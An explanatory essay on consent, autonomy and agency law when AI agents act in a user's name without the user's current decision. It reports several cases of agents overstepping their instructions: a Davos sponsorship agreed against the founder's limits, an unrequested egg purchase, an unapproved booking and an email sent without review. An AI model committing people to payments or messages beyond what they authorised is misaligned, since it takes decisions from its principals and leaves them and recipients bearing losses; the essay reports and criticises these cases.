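# Consent and autonomy when an AI agent acts in a person's name without their current decision

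## What it takes to act in someone else's name

Acting in another person's name means doing something that others will treat as that person's own act, such as answering a letter, accepting terms, signing a form or agreeing to a date. Secretaries, lawyers, relatives and officials have long done this for others, and law, medicine and government have rules about when they may. AI assistants with access to a person's accounts now do it too. They can send messages and make commitments, sometimes when the person has made no decision about the act. When this is permissible, and what can stand in for the missing decision, are primarily ethical questions.

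An ordinary case shows most of the difficulty. Hanna is on a nine-hour flight with no internet. Tom, a former colleague, emails to invite her to dinner on Saturday and says he must give the restaurant a number by six that evening. Hanna's assistant, which can read her email and calendar, sees that Saturday is free and replies from her address, "Lovely, count me in. Hanna." She lands three hours after Tom books the table.

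Hanna is the *principal*, the person in whose name someone acts. Whoever acts for her is the *agent*, and an *AI agent* is software in that role, able to take actions as well as answer questions. Tom, who gets the reply and relies on it, is the *recipient*. Hanna has not made a *current decision*, meaning a choice made now about this dinner. She may have made an earlier choice that covers it. If she told the assistant last month to accept invitations from friends whenever her calendar was clear, she gave a *standing permission*, which is consent in advance to a kind of act. The range of acts it covers is its *scope*, which is easy to dispute. Tom may not count as a friend, and Hanna may have been thinking of coffee, not dinner, when she gave the instruction.

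### Three ways to answer Tom

The assistant could have left a draft for Hanna to approve. Once she approved it, the message would be hers even if she typed none of it, and it would truthfully tell Tom that she had accepted. This holds only if her approval is a real decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming tool approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and it suspects that many click by reflex. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and these figures come from programming rather than correspondence. Still, the gap suggests that people consider a complete proposal more carefully than a series of small steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska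 and colleagues, 2026) lists what human oversight needs to be more than nominal: the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. Hanna meets the first two if she sees the full text and the recipient's name before the message is sent, and has time to read them.

The assistant could instead have written as itself: "This is Hanna's AI assistant. She is in the air until nine. Saturday looks free in her calendar, but she has not seen your email yet." Tom would then know that Hanna looks free but has not answered, and he could decide whether to hold a seat or give it away. Some products work this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of Claude that joins the workplace chat service Slack as a team member whom colleagues tag by name. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026),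 users on some business plans have also been able to add Claude to a Google Meet call as a visible participant since November 2026.

People who receive email from an AI agent's own address may still not know that an AI wrote it. In April 2026 the software company Nylas launched a test version of mailboxes for AI agents. Nylas (2026) presented them as a way for an agent to have its own identity "instead of access to a human's inbox", but in its documentation it advertises such an account as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account to anyone interacting with it". If Hanna's agent replied to Tom from one of these mailboxes, the reply would not come from Hanna's address, but Tom might still believe that a human assistant had written it.

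The assistant sent the reply as Hanna. Tom will assume that she read his email, thought about Saturday and wants to come. None of that happened, and he has no way to know. The same problem arises with ChatGPT's connection to Apple's Messages app. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the people he writes to would never learn that a third party was inside the conversation. How much a recipient infers depends on the setting. Someone who writes to a chief executive half expects an aide to answer, but Tom wrote to a friend and has less reason to expect that.

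Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that AI agents should identify their purpose and the principal who authorised them. They discuss what access agents should have to websites and online services, where this declaration helps the operator tell a user's delegate from an indiscriminate bot. Tom also needs to know whether Hanna has decided to come, and a message could truthfully identify her as the authorising principal yet leave him mistaken about that.

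### Forms of consent

In the same paper, Pattison and colleagues write that when a principal exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate needs no entitlement of its own, because it is only the means by which the principal uses hers. Hanna is the one entitled to accept Tom's invitation. The assistant has only as much of that power as she has given it, and she might have done that in several ways, or not at all.

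| Form of consent | What it would look like here | When Hanna gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Before boarding she writes: "If Tom asks about Saturday, say yes" | Before the act |
| Standing permission | Last month she told the assistant to accept friends' invitations when she is free | Before the act, for a whole kind of act |
| Consent implied by conduct | For weeks she has read the acceptances it sends and turned up to the dinners | Before the act, without words |
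| Ratification | She lands, reads the reply and tells Tom she is looking forward to it | After the act |
| Hypothetical consent | She would have said yes if anyone had asked | Never |

The rows overlap because "express" describes how a person consents and "standing" describes what the consent covers. A user who switches a setting to "always allow" gives consent that is both express and standing. A person's conduct can also create a standing permission, but only if they know what is going on. If Hanna never opens her sent folder, her silence about past acceptances does not imply permission, and neither does a default setting she has never noticed.

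Even when a person consents clearly in advance, new facts can emerge before the agent acts. Hanna said yes to dinner with Tom, for example, but his email may mention that her former husband is coming.

Ratification is a principal's later adoption of an act that was unauthorised when the agent did it. The law can treat it as binding. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the law can also hold a principal to an act she never adopted, if she led the recipient reasonably to believe that the agent had her authority. Ratification is morally awkward because nothing Hanna does at nine o'clock can change the fact that the assistant had no permission at six. Her options have also changed by nine, because Tom has booked and backing out now means letting him down. When she says yes on landing, she is deciding whether to back out, which is not what Tom asked her.

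Unlike the other kinds of consent, hypothetical consent is only a prediction that the person would consent. It may still help to justify an act, as it seems to when doctors treat an unconscious patient, but not because of anything the person has agreed to.

### Two ideas of autonomy

Whether Hanna has grounds for complaint if she would have accepted anyway depends on what autonomy is. The philosopher David Enoch separates two ideas of autonomy that people ordinarily treat as one. *Sovereignty* means having the final say over one's own affairs, whatever one would choose. The other idea, which Enoch calls non-alienation, means *living by one's own values*, so that a person's life fits her deep commitments, whoever makes the particular choice.

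Suppose that Hanna gave no permission, that Tom is an old friend with whom she has lost touch, and that few things matter to her more than keeping her friends. Judged by sovereignty, the assistant wronged her by saying yes for her, because that decision was hers to make. Guessing correctly is no defence, just as a neighbour who repaints her front door without asking wrongs her even if the colour is the one she was about to pick. But if the standard is how well her life fits her values, the assistant did well, because missing the deadline would have kept her from something she cares about.

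The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose Hanna did give the assistant standing permission to accept any professional invitation that suits her calendar, and it accepted one to a reception hosted by a tobacco company. Her father died of lung cancer, and she has refused that industry's money throughout her career. Sovereignty gives her little ground for complaint, because she made the rule, it covered the case, and she was free to draw it more narrowly. But the acceptance puts her name to something she finds repugnant. She might reply that no sensible reader would have understood her permission to cover such an event. The dispute would then be about the permission's scope rather than a conflict between two values, but her reply works only if the wording leaves room for it.

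The same split explains why people disagree about hypothetical consent. Defenders of sovereignty don't count a choice Hanna would have made as hers, because she did not make it. People who care mainly about living by one's values treat that hypothetical choice as evidence of her commitments, and so as a reason to act on it.

Neither idea covers every case. The choice between fish and lamb at the restaurant involves no deep commitment for Hanna, so the idea of living by one's values gives almost no guidance on it, while sovereignty still leaves the choice with her. For some people, though, having the final say is a deep commitment. A woman who prides herself on answering her own letters would feel estranged from a reply that software sent for her, however warm and accurate, and the reply would violate both her sovereignty and her values. The two ideas also require an agent to have different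 information. To respect sovereignty, it must find out whether Hanna said yes, which is usually a matter of record, but to act on her values it must work out what they are and how they apply to this dinner, and it can be confidently wrong about both.

### What assistants could do by late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send, reply to and forward email from a user's Gmail account. The user still had to ask for the action, 9to5Google reported, but a request to reply to an email could send the response without the user seeing it. By default, Claude needed approval before each send. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, tools that only read mail started at "Always allow" and those that write or delete started at "Needs approval", and an individual user could change either setting. On business plans, the organisation's owner decides whether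 members may turn off the approval requirement, so an employer can prevent staff from giving a standing permission they want to give.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval. A week after the announcement, Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* still described approval before every send as the default and did not mention Auto mode. By 27 November Anthropic had qualified this with the words "outside Auto mode". According to the updated page, Claude can send email in Auto mode without asking unless the check flags the message as risky or the user's organisation requires approval, and the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to be asked can switch to Manual, or set the tool to "Always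 ask" where that option exists.

So a person who changed nothing that autumn could have an assistant that no longer asks before it sends. She has given no standing permission in words, and her conduct implies one only if she noticed the change. In an ordinary session she will have asked for an email to be sent, so what she hasn't decided is mainly the wording. An automated safety check doesn't make that decision for her. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the version of Claude that operates a web browser, gives data leaks and instructions planted by an outsider as examples of what such a check looks for, and a cheerful yes to Tom is neither of these.

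The same guide shows a developer setting the scope of permission by type of action. In August 2026 it listed a manual mode, an automatic mode and a mode that skips all approvals. In every mode, Claude may not make purchases or create accounts, and it needs explicit permission to grant authorisations. Neither rule covers sending messages. Anthropic instead advises users to stay close to work with real consequences, and lists "messages sent as you", money and important files as examples.

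OpenAI was more cautious with text messages. On 20 August 2026 it released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a user's conversations, draft replies and send them (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*, 2026). By default, ChatGPT sends a message only after the user approves both the message and its recipients. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT update adds Apple Messages integration on Mac* reports that OpenAI stressed the need for approval in response to worries about privacy and control. Users can choose "Allow once" for a single message or "Always allow sending to this chat" (iClarified, 2026). The second option is a standing permission for one conversation, which the user can withdraw in the settings. OpenAI warns that this option removes the last review before a message goes out in the user's name.

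Permission limited to one conversation still covers anything anyone might say there, from dinner plans to a resignation. Other controls depend on what a message says or what an action would do. For tasks that start from a message thread, OpenAI advises users of its Codex agent to ask it to pause before it sends money, places an order or confirms a booking. In OpenAI's sample instruction, the agent looks for restaurants and drafts a reply, then checks in before it books. In Slack, a user who picks "Allow with review" sees every result before Claude posts it. Under "Allow", Anthropic explains, Claude holds back only what looks sensitive.

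Since July 2026, Claude has been able to run scheduled tasks while all of the user's devices are offline, so hours or days can pass between an instruction and the resulting action. In October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent". The more tasks an assistant starts on its own initiative, the harder it is to point to a user's request as the decision behind a message.

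### Why the decision is missing

A person may have made no current decision because nobody asked them for one. Suppose Tom's email had arrived while Hanna was at her desk, and the assistant had replied without asking her because its settings didn't require it to. Then someone, either Hanna or the product's designer, would have chosen to do without her answer. Answering would have taken her only a few seconds, but those seconds add up over a day of prompts, and Anthropic's case for Auto mode rests partly on sparing users the interruptions. That is a fair argument for letting people give standing permissions with a sensible scope, but a much weaker one for acting on behalf of someone who has given none.

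No one could reach her in time during the flight, because she was out of contact and Tom's deadline would pass before she was back. Without the deadline, the assistant could have waited until nine, and replying at once would have been another case of not asking. Even with the deadline, it had a way to keep her seat open without deciding for her, by telling Tom when she would land and asking whether the restaurant could be flexible.

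The hardest case is a person who can no longer decide. If Hanna had advanced dementia and the assistant went on accepting her friends' invitations, she could neither make the decision now nor ratify it or object later. The assistant could respect her sovereignty only by following whatever instructions she had left while she was able. A patient under anaesthetic is an intermediate case, unable to choose now but likely to have a view tomorrow about what others did in the meantime.

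An agent often cannot tell which of these cases it is facing. If the assistant asks Hanna a question and gets no answer, she could be flying over the Atlantic, ignoring her phone or in hospital.

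## The Davos sponsorship, agreed while the user slept

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Then he went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least a coffee with someone Heyneman would like to meet. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded, but it also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

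Heyneman could not pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the San Francisco startup Shortwave. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when a user's prompt gives the AI conflicting instructions. He told the Times that he recommends letting a bot draft any number of emails but not send any without checking first. Lee thus attributed the problem to the user's prompt in his first remark and, in his second, to a set-up that let the agent commit Heyneman while he slept. The Times did not print Heyneman's message, so outsiders cannot judge how badly its instructions conflicted.

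### An end and its limits

Heyneman's instruction had a goal, the speaking slot, and at least one limit, which the agent broke. Most instructions combine a goal with limits, although people often leave the limits unspoken because they seem obvious. An agent has to interpret both. "Get me a slot at Davos" does not mean a slot at any price, and an assistant told not to spend money could still reasonably offer to buy the Swiss businessman a coffee.

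The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives a test for whether an agent has authority to act. The Restatement summarizes American law on acting for others, and courts often follow it although it isn't a statute. An agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent therefore can't rely on an unreasonable reading of its instructions just because that reading lets it finish the task. The belief must also be reasonable when the agent acts, so authority ends once circumstances arise from which the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose Heyneman had allowed a modest payment, and at midnight his bank wrote to say that the company's account was empty. An agent with access to his email should then stop, although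 nobody has changed its instructions.

The test also allows some acts that the principal didn't specify. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, quoted in the online textbook Open Casebook, authority extends to acts that the principal's words imply and to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In the textbook's example, a person told to repair a car's brakes hardly needs separate permission to pick up a particular socket, and he obviously can't rely on the instruction to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Whether he may order the parts is the sort of question that section 2.02 is meant to settle.

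Accepting terms can be incidental as well. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that terms printed on packages of shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered the shingles and opened the packages. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the judges drew on the Restatement's comment about incidental acts. An AI agent that clicks through a website's terms to book a train is in much the same position as the roofers.

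The Davos sponsorship was not incidental to getting Heyneman a slot, because he had given instructions against it, and an act cannot be incidental to an objective when the principal has excluded it. This holds even if paying is the usual way for a little-known founder to get onto a stage, which would make sponsorship a means to a slot as opening the package is a means to a roof. Even if Heyneman had said nothing about money, the agent should have got a clear yes from him before promising a sum that he might be unable to pay.

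Lee's point about conflicting instructions does not do much to justify the agent's decision either. If no free slot existed, the agent could not meet both the goal and the limit, and it had discovered that its instructions did not cover the situation. Heyneman would wake up in a few hours, so it could have left him a message saying a slot was available for 24,000 francs and asking what he wanted to do. Nothing reported about the offer resembles the emergencies in which the law sometimes lets an agent exceed its instructions.

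On the reported facts, then, the agent had no actual authority to agree to the sponsorship, and strictly speaking it could not have had any. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, so the agent must be someone who can consent. Its rules fit software only by analogy, and the analogy matters when someone has to pay.

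### What the businessman could rely on

The businessman in Switzerland could not see Heyneman's instructions. The legal doctrine of *apparent authority* protects people in his position, but only if their belief in the agent's authority is reasonable and traceable to something the principal said or did. An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to be authorized.

Heyneman apparently never spoke to the businessman that night. At most, he gave the agent a means of texting people and left it running. How much that conveyed to the businessman depends on whether the texts were presented as Heyneman's own or as an AI assistant's, which the Times does not report. If the agent introduced itself as software, the businessman had to decide whether a founder would let software commit him to 24,000 francs, and he had good reason to ask. If the texts read as Heyneman's own, the businessman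 did not know an agent was involved and so had no belief about its authority, which makes apparent authority a poor fit for that case.

Section 2.05 of the Restatement fits it better. Under that rule, a person who carelessly causes someone to believe that a transaction is on his account can be liable if the other party justifiably relies on that belief and changes position to their own detriment. The businessman would have to show what he had done in reliance on the texts, such as turning away another sponsor. If Heyneman withdrew the next morning, the businessman may have done little in reliance on them by then.

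The size of the commitment weakens the businessman's case under either rule. People arrange dinners by text message, but a corporate event sponsor normally signs something. A seller who treats a tiny company's overnight text as a final agreement to pay $31,000 has skipped a check he could have made with one more message.

*Ratification* could have supplied the missing authority. A principal can ratify by words or conduct, but must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. Heyneman could not have kept the speaking slot and disowned the sponsorship that paid for it. By morning he knew what the agent had promised, and he told the organisers that he could not pay. He later paid to attend, but that looks like a new bargain made under threat of exclusion, and is weak evidence that he ratified the old one.

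A principal can also ratify an act by staying silent while others rely on it, but only if he knows about the act. Heyneman found out when he woke, but other users may learn much later. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public record of AI agent failures kept by the security firm Manifold. It lists 59 incidents since July 2025, and the median incident took 70 days to come to light.

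### Contracts that no one reviewed

Two parties can form a contract even if no person on one side has read it. The main US state rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, says that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being, the combination in the Davos case. FindLaw gives the same two rules for California, where Heyneman's company is based.

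Section 14 removes one objection to the sponsorship but does not prove that a contract existed. The US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains that, under laws based on the same model statute, an electronic act counts as assent only if someone carried it out with intent to agree. It adds that whoever wants to enforce the contract must prove that the parties formed it. Heyneman could tell the organisers that he did not intend to agree to the sponsorship. They could answer that he showed that intent by starting the agent and telling it to get a deal.

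The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it. This applies only if the agent's act is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision gives no test for attribution. It leaves that question, the hardest part of the Davos case, to other law, which might have been Swiss law in a dispute with Swiss organisers.

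The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to say more about attribution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, which binds no one until a state enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's act to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). The user need not know about the individual operation, and an unexpected result does not by itself defeat attribution. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will and treats attribution separately from liability. Deciding that the texts count as Heyneman's is usually a first step towards deciding what he owes, but other rules determine that.

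Under an optional article of the model law, the other party also may not rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Heyneman has a fair case on the first condition, since he had given instructions against the deal. But Lee told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust", and as more people learn this, it becomes harder for a user to claim that he could not have expected one to go wrong. Heyneman's case is weaker on the second condition, because a businessman who believed he was texting with an eager founder had no reason to suspect that the founder would be surprised. If the agent had said that it was an AI and that its user was asleep, the businessman would have had a reason to suspect it, so disclosure can protect the user as well as inform the recipient.

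One body of law treats the agent like an employee, the other like a tool. An employee can exceed its authority, and the principal is then not bound by the deal unless his own conduct misled the recipient. A tool has no authority to exceed, so a text sent with one is the user's own, much as a typed letter is the writer's even if he pressed the wrong key, and he needs a special exception to get out of it. UNCITRAL takes the second view and adds a narrow exception for unexpected actions. The choice between the two views could have made a $31,000 difference to Heyneman.

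### Being bound and having agreed

None of these rules depends on Heyneman having decided to sponsor anything. They bind people partly to protect recipients, who must be able to act on what they are told. That can be a good reason to make him pay, but it does not make the agent's promise his decision. Similarly, someone whose dog breaks a neighbour's fence may owe the price of the fence without having agreed to the damage.

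A principal can also consent to a contract without being bound by it. The Restatement says that for some contracts the law requires a signed record of the agent's authority, and that without one the principal is normally not bound. If a principal wanted such a deal badly and told her agent exactly what to agree to, she has consented in every sense that matters morally, even though the contract may fail.

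Heyneman's choice to let software negotiate for him overnight is a reason for him to bear some of the cost, but a weak reason to say that he agreed to be a sponsor. One could reasonably object that he consented to whatever deals the agent closed, because adults who delegate accept that their delegates will sometimes misjudge things. Delegation can work like this when the outcome is within the instructions, as when someone who tells an agent to book any hotel under $200 gets an ugly one at $190. But a person who knowingly takes a risk has not agreed to every possible outcome, least of all one he gave instructions against, as Heyneman did.

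The agent violated the founder's sovereignty by making a decision he had kept for himself. It served his values little better, since he wanted to be heard at Davos but did not want to arrive owing money he didn't have.

### Who should pay

The case for making the user pay is that he chose the tool, wrote the instruction and stood to gain from the result. He could also have required approval before the agent sent anything. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and text his friends, cheerfully accepts that risk and told the Times that human employees make mistakes too.

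The comparison with employees is less reassuring than Wild suggests. An employer can interview a candidate, give small jobs first and ask afterwards why something went wrong. Under the Restatement, a human agent also owes the principal a duty to stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions, so a principal who suffers a loss can claim against him. Software owes no such duty and has no money to pay a claim, so when it exceeds a limit, one of the people involved bears the whole loss.

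The recipient has a strong claim when he could not have known that the user hadn't approved the agreement. Quick agreements would be impossible if every restaurant and event organiser had to investigate whether a customer meant an ordinary message. His claim weakens as the deal gets larger or stranger, because checking takes about the same effort each time while a mistake costs the other side much more. Some institutions have begun to protect themselves by refusing agents. In October 2026, Vogel writes, large financial firms reported that personal AI agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, and one agent had telephoned a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said it would not let unvetted outside agents in, and the head of Schwab said his company was blocking unauthorised ones. A bank that blocks every agent avoids unauthorised instructions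 from them, but it also rejects instructions that customers did authorise.

An agent's maker can change the product for everyone, which neither the user nor the recipient can do. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests that makers will not do enough of this unprompted. In its model, users have a protected right to let agents run their accounts, and the agent's provider invests less in safety than would be best for everyone because it does not bear all the harm that automation causes to platforms and third parties. The model is about access to platforms, and its simulations are illustrative rather than estimates from real disputes, but the incentive is easy to recognise at Davos, where Tasklet's maker lost nothing in the reported settlement.

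Makers can fairly answer that Shortwave did not write Heyneman's instruction and could not have known what he could afford. If it had to pay for every bad deal, users would have less reason to write instructions carefully or check drafts, and it might remove features that people like Wild enjoy. UNCITRAL's model law leaves the matter open by preserving whatever claim a user has against the provider. Vogel reports that California now bars companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A claimant must still show that the company did something wrong.

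A sensible division depends on which loss is in dispute. The organisers had a poor claim to the full price they first wanted, because Heyneman never chose the sponsorship and they could have confirmed it with a single question. They had a much better claim to any money they had reasonably spent on holding his place, and Heyneman was the right person to ask first, since he had sent the agent to them. He in turn should be able to recover from the maker if the agent broke a clear limit. If his own message was ambiguous, he should bear more of the cost. He paid about 15% of the promised sum, which is not far from this result, although the payment resulted from a threat rather than a principle.

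### Eggs and a dinner table

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs near him. In under ten minutes it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery. He had asked it to compare prices and had not authorised a purchase, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*. OpenAI had said Operator would ask users to confirm before buying anything. The company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed and promised to improve it.

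The investor Jason Yeh had a similar experience in 2026 with an assistant called Instinct. According to a Forbes report that Vogel cites, he asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

Both users had asked for information. A person who asks what is available is usually getting ready to choose, but the agent made the choice for them. This error is simpler than the one at Davos, where Heyneman did want an arrangement and the agent had to work out which terms he would accept. Here the agent only had to recognize that "compare prices" doesn't mean "buy", which requires no weighing of the user's goals against their limits.

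The table booked for Yeh may have been a good one, but the booking could have suited his plans and still taken the choice from him. Fowler's order is harder to defend, whether judged by the result or by who made the choice, because a search for cheap eggs ended in a bill of more than $31.

Blame also falls differently in these cases. OpenAI should pay for the eggs because it had promised a specific check that did not run. The shop had no way to know that an order from a customer's own account was a mistake. The restaurant may also have lost money if it turned other diners away, and cancellation fees commonly cover such losses. It is entitled to something, but if Yeh's account is accurate, the assistant's maker has more reason to pay than Yeh, whose instruction left little room for misreading.

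### Limits that travel with a payment

A shop usually accepts such an order because the agent can show it has access to the customer's account. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, explains why this access proves little. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the right account, the payment service has a record of a charge, and the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate without connecting the charge to the task.

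OAuth, a standard many websites use, contributes to this. A user grants an application permission, and the application receives a token that it presents to gain access. If the user granted permission for checkout weeks earlier, the token still works on the day she says "search but don't buy". The retailer sees a valid token but not her newer instruction, which stays with the company that runs the agent.

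The same division appears in Zhang and Xu's delegation right, which they call scope-limited because an agent cannot exceed what the user's own account permits. Fowler's account evidently permitted buying eggs, so that limit alone would not have helped him. Zhang and Xu therefore also include explicit authorisation, a way to revoke it and records that others can audit in their proposed certification scheme.

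Luitel describes how the task's limits could be attached to the transaction. The agent company would first turn the user's request into rules that other computers can apply. For the shirt, the rules might allow a search of up to fifteen minutes and forbid the agent to buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. The user would see and approve these rules before the agent began. The company would then digitally sign a record linking the user's account, the particular agent and the task, and give the task a reference number that appears in every company's records. At checkout, the retailer would check the proposed purchase against the signed rules and refuse it, even though the account could otherwise buy. Each company would keep records that reveal later tampering, and the user would get a plain receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy and been stopped.

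Parts of this exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the limits a user approved and what each participant saw, and people can consult these records in a dispute. It does not determine who bears the loss, and Luitel adds that it does not specify how long companies must keep the evidence. According to CBS News, American Express verifies the identity of certain AI agents when they make a purchase and has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. Those customers do not have to wait for anyone to settle who was at fault, but the promise covers only the agents and customers that the company has chosen.

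Public rules lag behind. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. The bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. NIST's first effort concerns agents working inside organisations and defers work on consumer agents that move between companies, like the one that bought the eggs.

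A rule can also be mistranslated. "Under $30" may or may not include delivery, and a user who approves the structured version without reading it has approved someone else's interpretation. Signed records would make that error easier to find afterwards.

Such a system would not have stopped the Davos promise, because the agent moved no money that night and presented no token at a checkout. It agreed to a price in a text conversation, and the businessman had no signed record of what Heyneman had allowed.

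## Emails sent without a preview

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that her AI assistant had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The assistant was Instinct, the product that booked Jason Yeh's table. Its maker, Spear Street Technology, was still testing it with invited users. Stanton called the email "innocuous". Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reproduces a post in which she wrote that she had told the assistant it had broken her trust, and had disconnected her email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

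Two public registers of AI failures classify the episode differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) lists Stanton among the people harmed. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) treats the early reports about Instinct as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible in future, because nobody had documented any harm. An AI system wrote the OECD entry, which does not represent the organisation's official view, but people could reasonably disagree in the same way. Heyneman's agent broke his instructions and left him with a bill, whereas Stanton reported no loss, so her complaint, if she has one, is that she never decided to send the email.

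### Twenty students and an email to a professor

An experiment at Virginia Tech suggests that other people would share Stanton's reaction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They worked on the researchers' machine, with invented documents and a test email account.

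The students gave the agent five tasks: find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and pick out the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. After each task they rated the agent's success, its usefulness, their trust in it and how much supervision it needed, all from 1 to 5. On the same scale, they rated how well they had understood what it was about to do, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result by hand.

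| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send the email | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare the internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan the schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check the assignment files | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with every task except the schedule. High stakes alone cannot explain this, because the students rated the assignment files task much like the low-stakes ones, even though a mistake there could have meant submitting the wrong version for a grade. In that task the agent only named a file, and the student could open it before submitting anything.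 The agent sent the email before the student had read it, and nobody could call it back.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*: accepting that an agent did its work competently but wishing it had asked first. One student wrote that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided" but that letting it send the email unchecked might be risky. The reaction also appeared in the planning task, where eight students expressed surprise that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder without telling them.

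These results are weaker evidence of regret without error than they first appear. The email got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the unhappiness may have been about its quality. None of the seven ratings measured regret. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation step in their written comments, but the researchers had asked them to name the most confusing or risky part of the task. Their answers show that they agreed about the risk, but not whether they regretted the email.

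The students had also told the agent to send the email, because the task required it. One student acknowledged this but still wanted a person to review the message first, because the student might have wanted to add or leave out some context. So the experiment shows that people who ask for an email may still expect to read it before it is sent. It does not show how people react when an agent sends something they never asked for, as Stanton's agent did.

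The study's sample was also small and came from one department at one university. Each rating came from a single question the researchers wrote themselves, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw they used showed no drafts, so the result partly reflects that design. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the test account made the students' reaction milder than it would be with real email, but only a study with real email could confirm this.

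### Wronging someone without hurting them

Suppose a neighbour writes a thank-you card to Stanton's aunt and signs it with Stanton's name. The card is warm and accurate, the aunt is delighted, and Stanton had been meaning to write one herself. By the standard of sovereignty, the neighbour still wronged Stanton, because neither his good guess nor the aunt's pleasure makes the card Stanton's.

A sceptic could agree that Stanton had reason to be annoyed with Instinct but deny that anyone had wronged her. On this view, the email mattered only because it showed that the assistant might send something worse next time, and disconnecting it was a sensible precaution. Her post partly supports this reading, since her remark that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero" is about whether she can rely on the product in future.

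One way to separate the two complaints is to imagine that the company had proved to Stanton the next morning that the fault had happened only once and could not happen again. She would then have no reason for caution, but many people in her position would still reasonably want an apology. This suggests that the complaint was not only about the future. The wrong is a small one, though. Stanton herself called the assistant "a little naughty", and an apology and a working approval step would probably put things right.

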